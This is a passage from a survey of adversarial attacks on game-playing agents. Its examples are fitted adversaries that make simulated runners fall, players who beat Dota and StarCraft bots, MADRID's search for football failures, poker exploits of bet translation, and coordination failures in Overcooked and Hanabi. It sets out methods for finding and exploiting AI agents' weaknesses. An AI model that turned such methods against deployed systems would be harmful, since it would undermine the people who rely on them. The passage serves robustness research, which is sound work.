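| Contest | Games won by the fitted adversary | Games won by the random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | Under 1% |
| Sumo, human-like bodies | 88%, 62% and 45% against three victims | Under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | More than the best normal opponent, against the median victim | As many as 30–50% |

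A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so the high figures for Kick and Defend probably include many wins from misses that the goalkeeper did not cause. In the other two contests, the simple opponents almost never won. A human-like robot that applies no force presumably collapses too, so lying on the floor is not enough to beat the runner. The adversary had to find particular positions and movements that made the runner fall.

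### What happens when the victim cannot see its opponent

The adversary might still have won by getting in the runner's way. To check, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent with fixed numbers describing a typical starting position. The runner could no longer see what the opponent did, but the opponent could still block or trip it.

| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against the blinded runner |
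|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Fitted adversary | 86% | About 1% |

The runner did worse when it could not see a normal blocker. Against the adversary, being unable to see its opponent raised the runner's win rate from 14% to 99%. The adversary and the runner's body were the same in both conditions, so the runner that could see must have been losing because of how its network responded to what it saw. A perfect reasoner would never do worse for having extra information, because it could ignore whatever was useless.

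Gleave and colleagues also built a statistical model of the activations that normal opponents produce in the victim's network, then measured how far other opponents' activations departed from it. The adversary's were the most unusual, but a random opponent's were nearly as unusual, and it hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass or Sumo. So in those two contests, behaviour unlike anything in the victims' training was not enough by itself to make them fail. The adversary had searched for the unfamiliar behaviour that the victim handled worst.

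The attack worked much less well in a version of Sumo with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suspect this is because the victim observes only 15 numbers for its opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a human-like body, which gives the adversary fewer ways to confuse it. But four legs also make a robot harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Simpler observations do not always prevent such attacks. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), robots that observed only a few numbers trained alongside a simulated human who moved at random. An adversary then took over the human's role and learned that loitering near a corner made a robot freeze. Loitering was unfamiliar to the robots because they had trained with random movement.

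Gleave and colleagues tried to fix the runner by training it further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. When they included normal blockers in the training, the runner kept more of that ability, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. They won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, which suggests that the extra training had at least removed the easiest way to confuse the runner.

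### A fighting-game bot and a crouching player

Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already encountered this problem in a commercial video game. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, players try to knock each other off a platform. After two weeks of self-play, their bot scored 65 knockouts and conceded 36 against ten ranked professionals at two tournaments.

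Then one player crouched at the edge of the platform. The bot stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suggest that the bot had never faced such a passive opponent, because it had trained only against old copies of itself.

Some of their bots also learned to exploit a weakness of this kind in the game's built-in computer player. They stood at the edge of the platform and let the computer player start a two-part attack. The first blow landed, but the second missed and carried the computer player off the platform. The bots took a little damage but got a knockout, and the tactic worked reliably because the computer player kept making the same mistake.

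### OpenAI's one-against-one Dota bot

Dota 2 is a battle game in which each player controls a hero with special abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march towards the enemy base, which is guarded by towers. Teams normally have five players, but OpenAI first trained a bot for the one-against-one version.

According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), each day's newest version of the bot won 26 of 27 games against six current and former professionals between 7 and 11 August 2017. The one loss was to Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and then healed. The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI's team had chosen which sets of items the bots could buy in training and had not included one with an early wand,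 which they then added.

Sumail, a top one-against-one player, lost 0–6 to the latest bot and called it unbeatable, but won two of three games against the previous day's version. OpenAI then let players at an event try to beat the bot by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

- *Creep pulling*: the player got the bot's creeps to give chase just as they appeared. By repeating this, the player could lead dozens of them around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell without their support.
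- *Early speed*: two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, let the player outpace the bot at the start and get a quick first kill. The player then had to use that lead to kill it once more.
- *Early spells*: the player hit the bot with three to five "razes", a damaging spell, in a short time. Several players with ratings of 6,000 to 7,000 managed this, while 58% of all players were rated below 3,000.

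OpenAI did not report how many of the games the players won, so the event shows that the methods could work but not how reliably. Creep pulling comes closest to nonsense, since the player runs around the map instead of fighting, but it has a clear purpose and the player must time it correctly again and again. The third method is mostly skilful play. Another odd idea, distracting the bot with couriers, the units that carry items, did not work.

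### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI's later system, OpenAI Five, controlled a team of five heroes. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games. OpenAI (2019) said it had known that clever strategies could beat the one-against-one bot, but did not know how vulnerable the new system was to them. To find out, it let anyone play against OpenAI Five online for four days.

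*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

Most of the people who beat OpenAI Five were strong players. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the 115 winners had an average rating of 6,500. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said nobody had found the easy exploits that affect hand-programmed bots, even though players were working together to list OpenAI Five's weaknesses.

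One team did find a repeatable method and won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, its players avoided group fights, attacked along separate paths and killed creeps before they reached the team's base. They also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to escape and to attack buildings. A team with an even chance in every game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so this team was probably the clear favourite by then. Its players acted as a fitted adversary does, although they must also have been good at Dota.

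OpenAI Five's training was more varied than that of the earlier bots. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, with random variation in the heroes and the items they bought. This may explain why surprises like Pajkatt's wand were less effective against it. But Berner and colleagues did not train an adversary against it, and people might have found weaknesses with much more practice than four days of public play allowed.

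A random player would have had no realistic chance against OpenAI Five. On OpenAI's rating scale, random play is rated 0 and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. OpenAI Five reached 200, about 24 times that lead, early in its training.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind built the search for weaknesses into the training of AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of programs with three roles:

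- *Main agents* are the programs that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They trained against themselves and against saved versions of every program in the league.
- *Main exploiters* trained to beat the main agents and did not need to beat anyone else.
- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that would beat every program in the league.

An exploiter is thus an adversary fitted to a victim that keeps training. DeepMind (2019) explains that exploiters are meant to expose the main agent's flaws, not to maximise their own win rate against all players. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy for the main agents to train against. It then reset the exploiter to a network that imitated human players, so that the exploiter could look for another weakness.

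The main agents also played more often against opponents that beat them. Suppose an agent beats three opponents in 95%, 70% and 40% of games. If it played them equally often, a third of its games would be against an opponent it already beats almost every time. In the simplest version of AlphaStar's rule, the share of games against each opponent is proportional to how often the agent fails to win, so the shares are 5%, 32% and 63%. The agent therefore plays many games against a rare strategy that beats it, even if that strategy is only one of hundreds in the league.

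In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part added. With ordinary self-play alone, an agent's worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%. When it also practised against the past versions it struggled against, this rose to 71%. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the strongest built-in bot scores 603. A measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 62%.

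The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were getting harder to exploit. The main agents also improved against programs that followed human strategies and were not used in training. On the public StarCraft II server, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

Those public games do not show how well AlphaStar would have resisted a person who studied it. It played under anonymous accounts, and its opponents were not told who they faced. The researchers stopped an earlier round of testing after players identified it. Vinyals and colleagues say the tests did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. OpenAI Five faced a harder test in this respect, because its opponents knew what they were playing and could try again.

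An earlier version of AlphaStar had already shown that results from private matches can mislead. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* reports that AlphaStar won five games in a row against the professional MaNa in December 2018, but lost their live game the following month. The version that played live had a more restricted view of the map, and a single game is weak evidence.

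The league may also have missed strategies that no human would try. Every exploiter started by imitating people, and the training penalised the programs for moving far from human play. This helped them discover useful strategies in a very complicated game, but it probably made them less likely to find a strategy as odd as lying on the floor. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave exploiters specific goals to pursue, and found that they were much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

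### Searching for football situations

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues introduced MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a strong program goes wrong, instead of training a new opponent. They tested it on TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to control a team in a simulated football game.

MADRID compares TiZero with weaker *reference teams*, which were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. A goal counts as 1, no goal as 0 and a conceded goal as −1. From the same starting situation, a reference team plays against TiZero, and TiZero plays against a copy of itself. The difference is an estimate of TiZero's *regret*, or how much better it could have done:

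regret = (reference team's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against itself).

If the reference team scores and TiZero fails to, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If TiZero concedes instead, it is 1 − (−1) = 2. The search then works as follows:

1. It divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is, and starts with random positions for the players.
2. It picks a stored situation and shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts.
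3. It plays out the new situation for 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game, and averages the regret over four attempts.
4. It keeps the new situation if the regret is higher than for the one already stored for that area and that reference team.

In completely random situations, TiZero did at least as well as the reference teams on average. After the search, a weaker team did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored situations. As with the simulated runner, searching for mistakes revealed far more weaknesses than random testing did.

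TiZero made some basic mistakes, such as passing to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shooting into its own goal. It also defended badly against opponents who ran slowly with the ball. TiZero's players always sprint, so they would rarely have met a slow attacker in self-play. Its defenders tried to block the attacker's path instead of tackling, and in one example a slow player walked past three of them and scored.

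The 90% figure describes situations that MADRID selected because TiZero did badly in them, so it doesn't measure how often TiZero would lose a full match. Each situation was attempted only four times, so some of the highest regret scores were probably partly luck. An opponent would also have to reach these situations in a real game. Running slowly is easy to copy from any position, so that weakness is more practical to exploit than one that depends on a particular arrangement of 20 players.

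### Results from 2026

Newer methods also search for varied weaknesses. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) contrasts this search with self-play, which is used to find the most robust strategy rather than all the different ways to beat a given opponent.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play programs by taking away some of their available actions, mostly in small poker games. An adversary that chose which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The programs did not recover with further training. An ordinary opponent cannot remove a player's options, so the result is mainly further evidence that targeted interference is much worse than random interference.

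In a more direct test, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a program trained to play the fighting game Street Fighter in single-player mode with programs trained by several two-player methods, including a league like AlphaStar's. The researchers then froze each program and trained an exploiter to beat it. The programs trained by two-player methods were generally harder to exploit, but each one's exploiter eventually won more than half its games.

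## Poker and rock-paper-scissors programs that play safe or exploit weak players

Every program in the Street Fighter test eventually lost to an opponent trained against it. In one form of poker, however, researchers have computed a strategy that no opponent can beat by a noticeable amount, even over a lifetime of play.

In two-player *Texas hold'em*, each player gets two private cards, and both share five more that appear face up in stages. Before the deal, one player must bet a fixed amount called the *big blind*, and the other must bet half as much. In each of four betting rounds, a player can *fold* (give up the hand), *call* (match the other player's bet) or *raise*. In *limit* hold'em, the rules fix the size of every raise. In *no-limit* hold'em, a player can bet any amount up to everything they have (going *all-in*).

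### A nearly perfect strategy for limit hold'em

Bowling, Burch and colleagues first announced the program Cepheus in 2015 and describe it in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). Two-player limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. At each one, their method keeps a running total of *regret* for every action, meaning how much more the program would have won by always choosing that action there. It resets negative totals to zero and picks each action with probability proportional to its total. If the totals are 0 for folding, 2 for calling and 6 for raising, the program calls a quarter of the time and raises the rest of the time.

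Two copies of the strategy improved against each other in this way for 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers. This is a kind of self-play, but each round covered every decision in the game, so it could not leave a weakness like KataGo's with rings.

Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 big blinds per 1,000 hands. To show how little this is, Bowling and colleagues imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That makes 61 million hands, from which the opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds. But luck alone typically moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds, and so the total by

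5 × √61,000,000 ≈ 39,000.

The expected profit is only about 1.5 times this, so Cepheus would still have roughly a 6% chance of finishing ahead. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because no one could reliably tell Cepheus from a perfect player by looking at a lifetime of results.

### Why safe play profits from mistakes, and why it leaves money behind

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips in the last betting round, and a minimax player bets 100. It makes two thirds of these bets with strong hands and one third as bluffs. An opponent with a middling hand can beat only the bluffs. Calling wins 200 chips one time in three and loses 100 two times in three, for an average of 0, the same as folding. The opponent therefore loses nothing by always calling with middling hands, or by always folding them.

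But if the opponent calls with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff, the call loses 100 chips every time, and the minimax player wins them without having studied the opponent. Many beginners' mistakes are of this kind, such as calling with hopeless cards or folding very good ones.

A player who knew that the opponent always called with middling hands would stop bluffing. In three typical bets against such a caller, the minimax player wins 200 chips twice and loses 100 once on a bluff, for an average of 100. Giving up the third hand instead of bluffing raises the average to 133. Neil Burch, one of Cepheus's creators, called himself very bad at poker and said a professional might win more from him than Cepheus would, according to The Dish's *A Computerized Card Shark* (2015).

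Matches against older programs show how much Cepheus leaves behind. All figures are big blinds per 1,000 hands.

| Program | Loses to a best response | Loses to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Cepheus won between 4% and 25% of what a best response would have won. Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, although a best response would have won 235 big blinds per 1,000 hands against it. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version but was far more exploitable, so a program's results against a strong opponent did not reliably show how exploitable it was.

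Cepheus won more from people. Visitors to its website played more than 3.5 million hands and lost 170 big blinds per 1,000. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their losses on the other half, to avoid mistaking lucky players for skilled ones. The weakest fifth lost 225 big blinds per 1,000 hands and the strongest fifth lost 87. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 big blinds per 1,000 hands from a weaker opponent.

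### Bets of an unexpected size

The no-limit game played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for the method behind Cepheus. For years, the leading programs instead solved a smaller version of the game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, often just a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program had to *translate* it to one of the allowed sizes.

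Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, studied the usual rule, which treats a real bet as the known bet closest to it in ratio. If the pot is 100 chips and each player has 900 left, the boundary between a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet is √(100 × 900) = 300, so the program treats a bet of 290 as a bet of 100.

Say that the program has a 35% chance of winning the hand and that neither player will bet again. Calling a bet of 100 would gain

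0.35 × 200 − 0.65 × 100 = +5 chips

on average, so the program calls. But it has to pay 290, and the real average is

0.35 × 390 − 0.65 × 290 = −52 chips.

The program should have folded. The opponent can also use the error in the other direction, to bluff with small bets. By the same rule, the program treats a bet of 11 chips as a bet of 100. If it folds half the time, the bluffer gains 100 chips when it folds and loses 11 when it doesn't, an average profit of 44.5 chips. A bluff of 100 chips would only break even.

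Schnizlein and colleagues built a player that exploited this weakness without looking at its own cards. It called until three shared cards were showing, then made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-sized. In the next round it made the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in. By then the pot was much larger than the pot size in the program's stored strategy, and the program folded too often. With a big blind of $2, the player won $27 a hand. By comparison, the winner of the previous year's no-limit competition beat the runner-up by $0.22 a hand.

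This opponent perhaps came closer than any other in these experiments to winning with nonsense, since its bets had no connection with its cards. But Schnizlein and colleagues had chosen the bet sizes to exploit the program's translation rule, and odd sizes hurt the program only when they were well chosen. When the opponent used its own sound strategy with bets of 75% or 125% of the pot, neither side gained a measurable advantage. Another opponent made large bets on weak hands and small bets on strong ones, and lost more than $5 a hand.

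Schnizlein and colleagues proposed choosing at random between the two nearest known bet sizes, with more weight on the closer one. Under their formula, the program would treat the bet of 290 as pot-sized 53% of the time and as all-in 47% of the time. It would fold when it treated the bet as all-in, which cuts its average loss from 52 chips to 27. With random translation, the player that ignored its cards lost $5.66 a hand instead of winning $27. In a miniature game where they could measure exploitability exactly, random translation reduced it for every set of bet sizes they tried, but never to zero. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, later showed that the earlier translation rules were highly exploitable and proposed another.

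### A simple search beats the leading programs

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found that the best programs of the time had much larger weaknesses than their results suggested. Their attacker, *local best response*, has access to the program's strategy. It works as follows:

1. It starts with every pair of private cards that the program could hold, all equally likely.
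2. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities. If the program would raise with a pair of aces 90% of the time and with a weak hand 10% of the time, a raise makes aces nine times as likely relative to that weak hand.
3. For each action of its own, it calculates the average result on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards. For a bet, it includes the chance that the program folds at once.
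4. It chooses the action with the highest average.

This search looks only one action ahead, and it bets too early when allowed to. It did best when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two betting rounds. The table shows the search's highest winnings against each opponent. A player who always folds loses 750 big blinds per 1,000 hands, because the forced bets average three quarters of a big blind.

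| Opponent | Big blinds lost per 1,000 hands |
|---|---|
| Act1 (third in the 2016 competition) | 3,302 |
| Slumbot (second in 2016) | 4,020 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Always calls | About 50,000 |
| Chooses at random | 80,700 |

All four competition programs lost more than four times as much as they would have by folding every hand. Yet the top three programs of 2016 had beaten one another by less than 24 big blinds per 1,000 hands. Act1 was the hardest to exploit, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

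Random play lost about 16 times as much as the worst of these programs did, so a random player has about as little chance in poker as in chess.

Most of the losses came from how the programs grouped their cards. The local search won thousands of big blinds even when it could bet only the pot or all-in, sizes that the programs were almost always built to handle. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but was built to handle only those two sizes. An opponent limited to the same sizes could win at most 90 big blinds per 1,000 hands from it. With 56 sizes, the search won 2,403, and random translation lowered this only to about 1,981.

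### Solving the hand again

Later programs avoid translation by solving part of the game during play. When the opponent makes an unexpected bet, the program adds that exact bet to its model and re-solves the rest of the hand. In the earlier example, it would calculate that calling a bet of 290 into a pot of 100 needs a 43% chance of winning, and fold the hand with a 35% chance.

The new solution also has to protect the program against hands it rates as unlikely. If the program gave aces almost no probability, it might find a strategy that did well on average but lost heavily to aces, and the opponent could then deliberately play aces in a way that led to this situation. The program therefore looks for a solution in which none of the opponent's possible hands does better than it could have against the original strategy.

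This method was a key part of Libratus, which in 2017 became the first program to defeat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. DeepStack, another 2017 program, solves the hand again at every decision. It beat local best response. More recent work trains programs to choose which bet sizes to include each time they solve.

Nobody has measured how exploitable a program for the full no-limit game is, because the calculation is still too large. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a program is safe. When Lisý and Bowling restricted the local search to pot-sized and all-in bets against the program that distinguished every hand, the search lost 536 big blinds per 1,000 hands, although a true best response with the same bets would have won 90. Current programs no longer have the weaknesses that made their predecessors lose, but nobody has measured a limit on how much they can lose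 on average, as was done for Cepheus.

### The 1999 rock-paper-scissors contest

A perfect strategy for rock-paper-scissors needs only a fair source of random numbers. The poker researcher Darse Billings nevertheless organised a programming contest for the game in 1999, with matches of 1,000 rounds. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999), he told entrants not to submit a random player because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". He entered one himself, among the simple programs he added to the field.

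Random play averages 0 against every opponent, including weak ones, so it can't get far ahead. In a zero-sum tournament, the scores of the whole field also average 0, so the random player's expected score is exactly average. Its rank depends on the field. If a few terrible programs lose hundreds of points, most of the others can finish above 0, which puts the random player somewhat below the middle. In a later online contest, random programs won about half their matches and tended to rank near the middle, while the leaders won 80–90%, according to RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

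Luck still affects single matches. A random player's score after 1,000 rounds typically differs from 0 by about 26 points. Bédard-Couture and Kharma report in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* that the 1999 rules counted any score within 50 points as a tie, so a random player would tie about 95% of its matches.

One entrant, Tim Dierks's program Nostradamus, did beat the random player every time. Dierks worked out how the computer's random-number generator produced its numbers, so his program could predict them. Billings gave it an unofficial prize and kept it out of the main contest. A player is safe only if its opponent cannot predict its choices, and a computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed calculation.

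#### How Iocaine Powder won

The winner, Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, uses several methods to predict the opponent's next move. One counts how often the opponent has played each shape. Others search for earlier occurrences of the most recent sequence of moves and look at what the opponent played next.

Iocaine Powder also allows for opponents who are trying to predict it. If a method predicts rock, the obvious reply is paper. But an opponent who expects paper will throw scissors, which rock beats, and an opponent who expects that rock will throw paper, which scissors beat. The program tracks how well each method and each level of second-guessing would have scored so far, and plays the most successful one. It soon settles on paper against an opponent that always throws rock, but it needs a different level of second-guessing against one that always tries to beat its last move.

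In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) reran 43 programs from this contest and its successor in 2000 and tested newer learning methods against them. The table gives average scores per 1,000-round match.

| Program | Against the whole field | Worst average loss to one program |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner in 2000) | +288 | 4 |
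| PopRL (2023) | +258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder | +255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | +232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | +201 | 46 |
| Random | 0 | 1 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Iocaine Powder won far more than the random player and was almost as hard for the other programs to beat. Phasenbott won nearly as much but had a weakness that another program exploited. The top programs' small losses do not prove that they are safe, because none of the other 42 programs had been tailored to beat them. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program, the programs' worst losses rose from an average of 316 points to 420.

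Programs that look for patterns can also be deceived. Lee Daniel Crocker, an entrant in 1999, described a program that played predictably for several rounds, then switched to whatever would beat an opponent exploiting the pattern. Jason Hutchens, whose program MegaHAL came third according to the ICGA, an association for computer games, expected such a program to lose more points as bait than it would win back. Another participant, David desJardins, replied that any opponent whose play is not random must have a weakness that can be used to win back the points lost as bait. He was right that some strategy can do this, but a particular program may not find it within 1,000 rounds.

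### Safe exploitation

Researchers have looked for ways to win more from weak players without being open to this kind of trap. In an algorithm that Ganzfried and Sandholm published in 2015, a player risks only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes. Let v be the value of the game and kₜ the budget before round t, starting from 0. In each round, the player does three things:

1. It considers only strategies whose worst-case average is at least v − kₜ.
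2. From these, it plays the strategy xₜ that does best against its model of the opponent.
3. After the opponent plays aₜ, it updates the budget to kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + E(xₜ, aₜ) − v.

The budget cannot fall below 0, because the first step limits how much the player can lose. Summing the third step over T rounds gives a total expected result of Tv + kₜ, which is at least Tv. The player is therefore as safe over the whole match as a minimax player, even if its model of the opponent is completely wrong.

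Rock-paper-scissors can be modified so that the opponent may also skip a round and lose one point. The player starts by mixing the three shapes equally, and the opponent skips. The budget is now 1, so the player can risk throwing paper with certainty if the opponent seems to favour rock. If the opponent throws scissors, the budget returns to 0 and the player goes back to the equal mixture, having lost nothing overall.

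In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the budget never grows, because every move the opponent makes scores 0 on average against the equal mixture. Any attempt to exploit an opponent therefore carries risk, as Billings told the entrants. Poker is more favourable because hopeless calls and bad folds lose chips even to a minimax player. But a poker player often doesn't see the opponent's cards, and can then add to the budget only the amount the opponent's mistakes must have lost with any possible hand.

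A player who accepts a limited risk can do more. *Restricted Nash response* assumes that the opponent follows the model m with probability p, and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most. It chooses the strategy x that maximises

p × E(x, m) + (1 − p) × (worst case of x).

With p = 0 this is minimax play, and with p = 1 it is the best response to the model. One of the simple programs in the 1999 contest threw scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% of the time each. The table shows four ways to play against it.

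| Strategy | Average against this program | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Each shape 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock in 1/3 of rounds, equal mixture in the rest | +0.13 | −0.33 |
| Rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 | +0.27 | −0.33 |
| Always rock | +0.40 | −1 |

The third strategy wins twice as much as the second for the same risk. It never throws paper, which loses to scissors, this program's favourite shape. Restricted Nash response produces the third strategy when p is between about 56% and 83%, the equal mixture when p is lower, and constant rock when p is higher.

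PopRL, the best learning program in Lanctot and colleagues' tests, uses a similar idea in training. It plays some games against the contest programs and others against a second learner of the same kind, which looks for its weaknesses. PopRL won almost as much from the contest programs as Greenberg did, and lost at most 11 points per match on average to any one of them.

Other methods allow for errors in the model of the opponent. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one, so the expected result stays above the minimax level with high probability. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) aims to exploit an opponent effectively even when the model is somewhat wrong, and to protect against deception.

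For large games, where nobody has a perfect strategy, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) starts from a program's existing strategy and keeps the worst-case loss from exploiting an opponent no larger than that strategy's own. This guarantee is weak if the original program can lose several big blinds a hand to a simple search, as the poker programs of 2016 could.

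## Games with partners or several players

In two-player poker, a hopeless call by one player always benefits the other. In partnership games, a bad move by one player also hurts their partner, because they share a result. The minimax guarantee does not apply to a plan that depends on the partner.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which a program aims for the best shared result, worth 8 points, but gets only 1 when its partner errs. The table uses these two numbers and adds a second plan, in which the program does the whole job alone. The random partner picks each of its two options half the time.

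| Program's plan | Partner does its part | Partner does something else | Random partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed plan | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Work alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agreed plan scores higher than working alone if the partner is competent, but lower if the partner plays randomly. A cautious program can guarantee itself 5 points by working alone, which is 3 fewer than the agreed plan earns with a competent partner.

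If the partner does its part with probability p, the agreed plan averages 1 + 7p, which is more than 5 when p is above 4/7, or 57%. Reaching 57% is harder than it sounds because most joint plans have many steps. A partner who gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten only 60% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is 35%.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested partners in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. To earn 20 points, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. The researchers built five kitchens that needed different kinds of coordination.

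Some of the agents trained by self-play, and others trained in a group of three. A third kind trained to cook with a model that imitated people. To make this model, the researchers collected about 16 games between humans in each kitchen and split them into two sets. They made the model from one set and a second imitation model from the other, then tested every agent with the second model.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model as a partner, they struggled to match even a program that only imitated people. The agent trained with the first human model did much better.

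Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, the self-play agents used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they went round in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

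Most of these people were trying to cook, but others mainly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. The researchers left those people's games out of the main analysis. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance, presumably because a model of people who cooperate is less useful with people who don't.

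A program can also do badly if its model of its partner is wrong. Carroll and colleagues tested a program that planned its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well when it had an exact model of that partner. When it had a different model of human play, it often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game.

Training with an imperfect human model may help partly because it exposes the agent to more varied behaviour. Carroll and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, since training in a group should also add variety and those agents failed too. But a group of three agents that learn together may not vary much. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives some evidence that variety helps. In its test of four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi, which had trained on several ways of working together,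 scored above the average for a person with an expert human partner.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The team loses a life for each card it plays out of order, and the game ends after three such mistakes.

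Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which the hint "blue" can mean "play your leftmost card", whatever that card's colour. Two copies of one agent can learn this code together, but a new partner has no way to know it.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much such codes matter. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point, and then paired agents that had not trained together.

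| Training method | Score with itself | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first method produced teams that played almost perfectly but scored very poorly when the researchers swapped their members. In one mixed pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Neither agent was weak or random, but together they scored about a tenth of what each scored with a copy of itself.

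#### How other-play works

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, since a pair that trains together can agree on any of them. A stranger who has also settled on one of the nine will match it one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The two would average 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which stands out because it is the only one with a different value.

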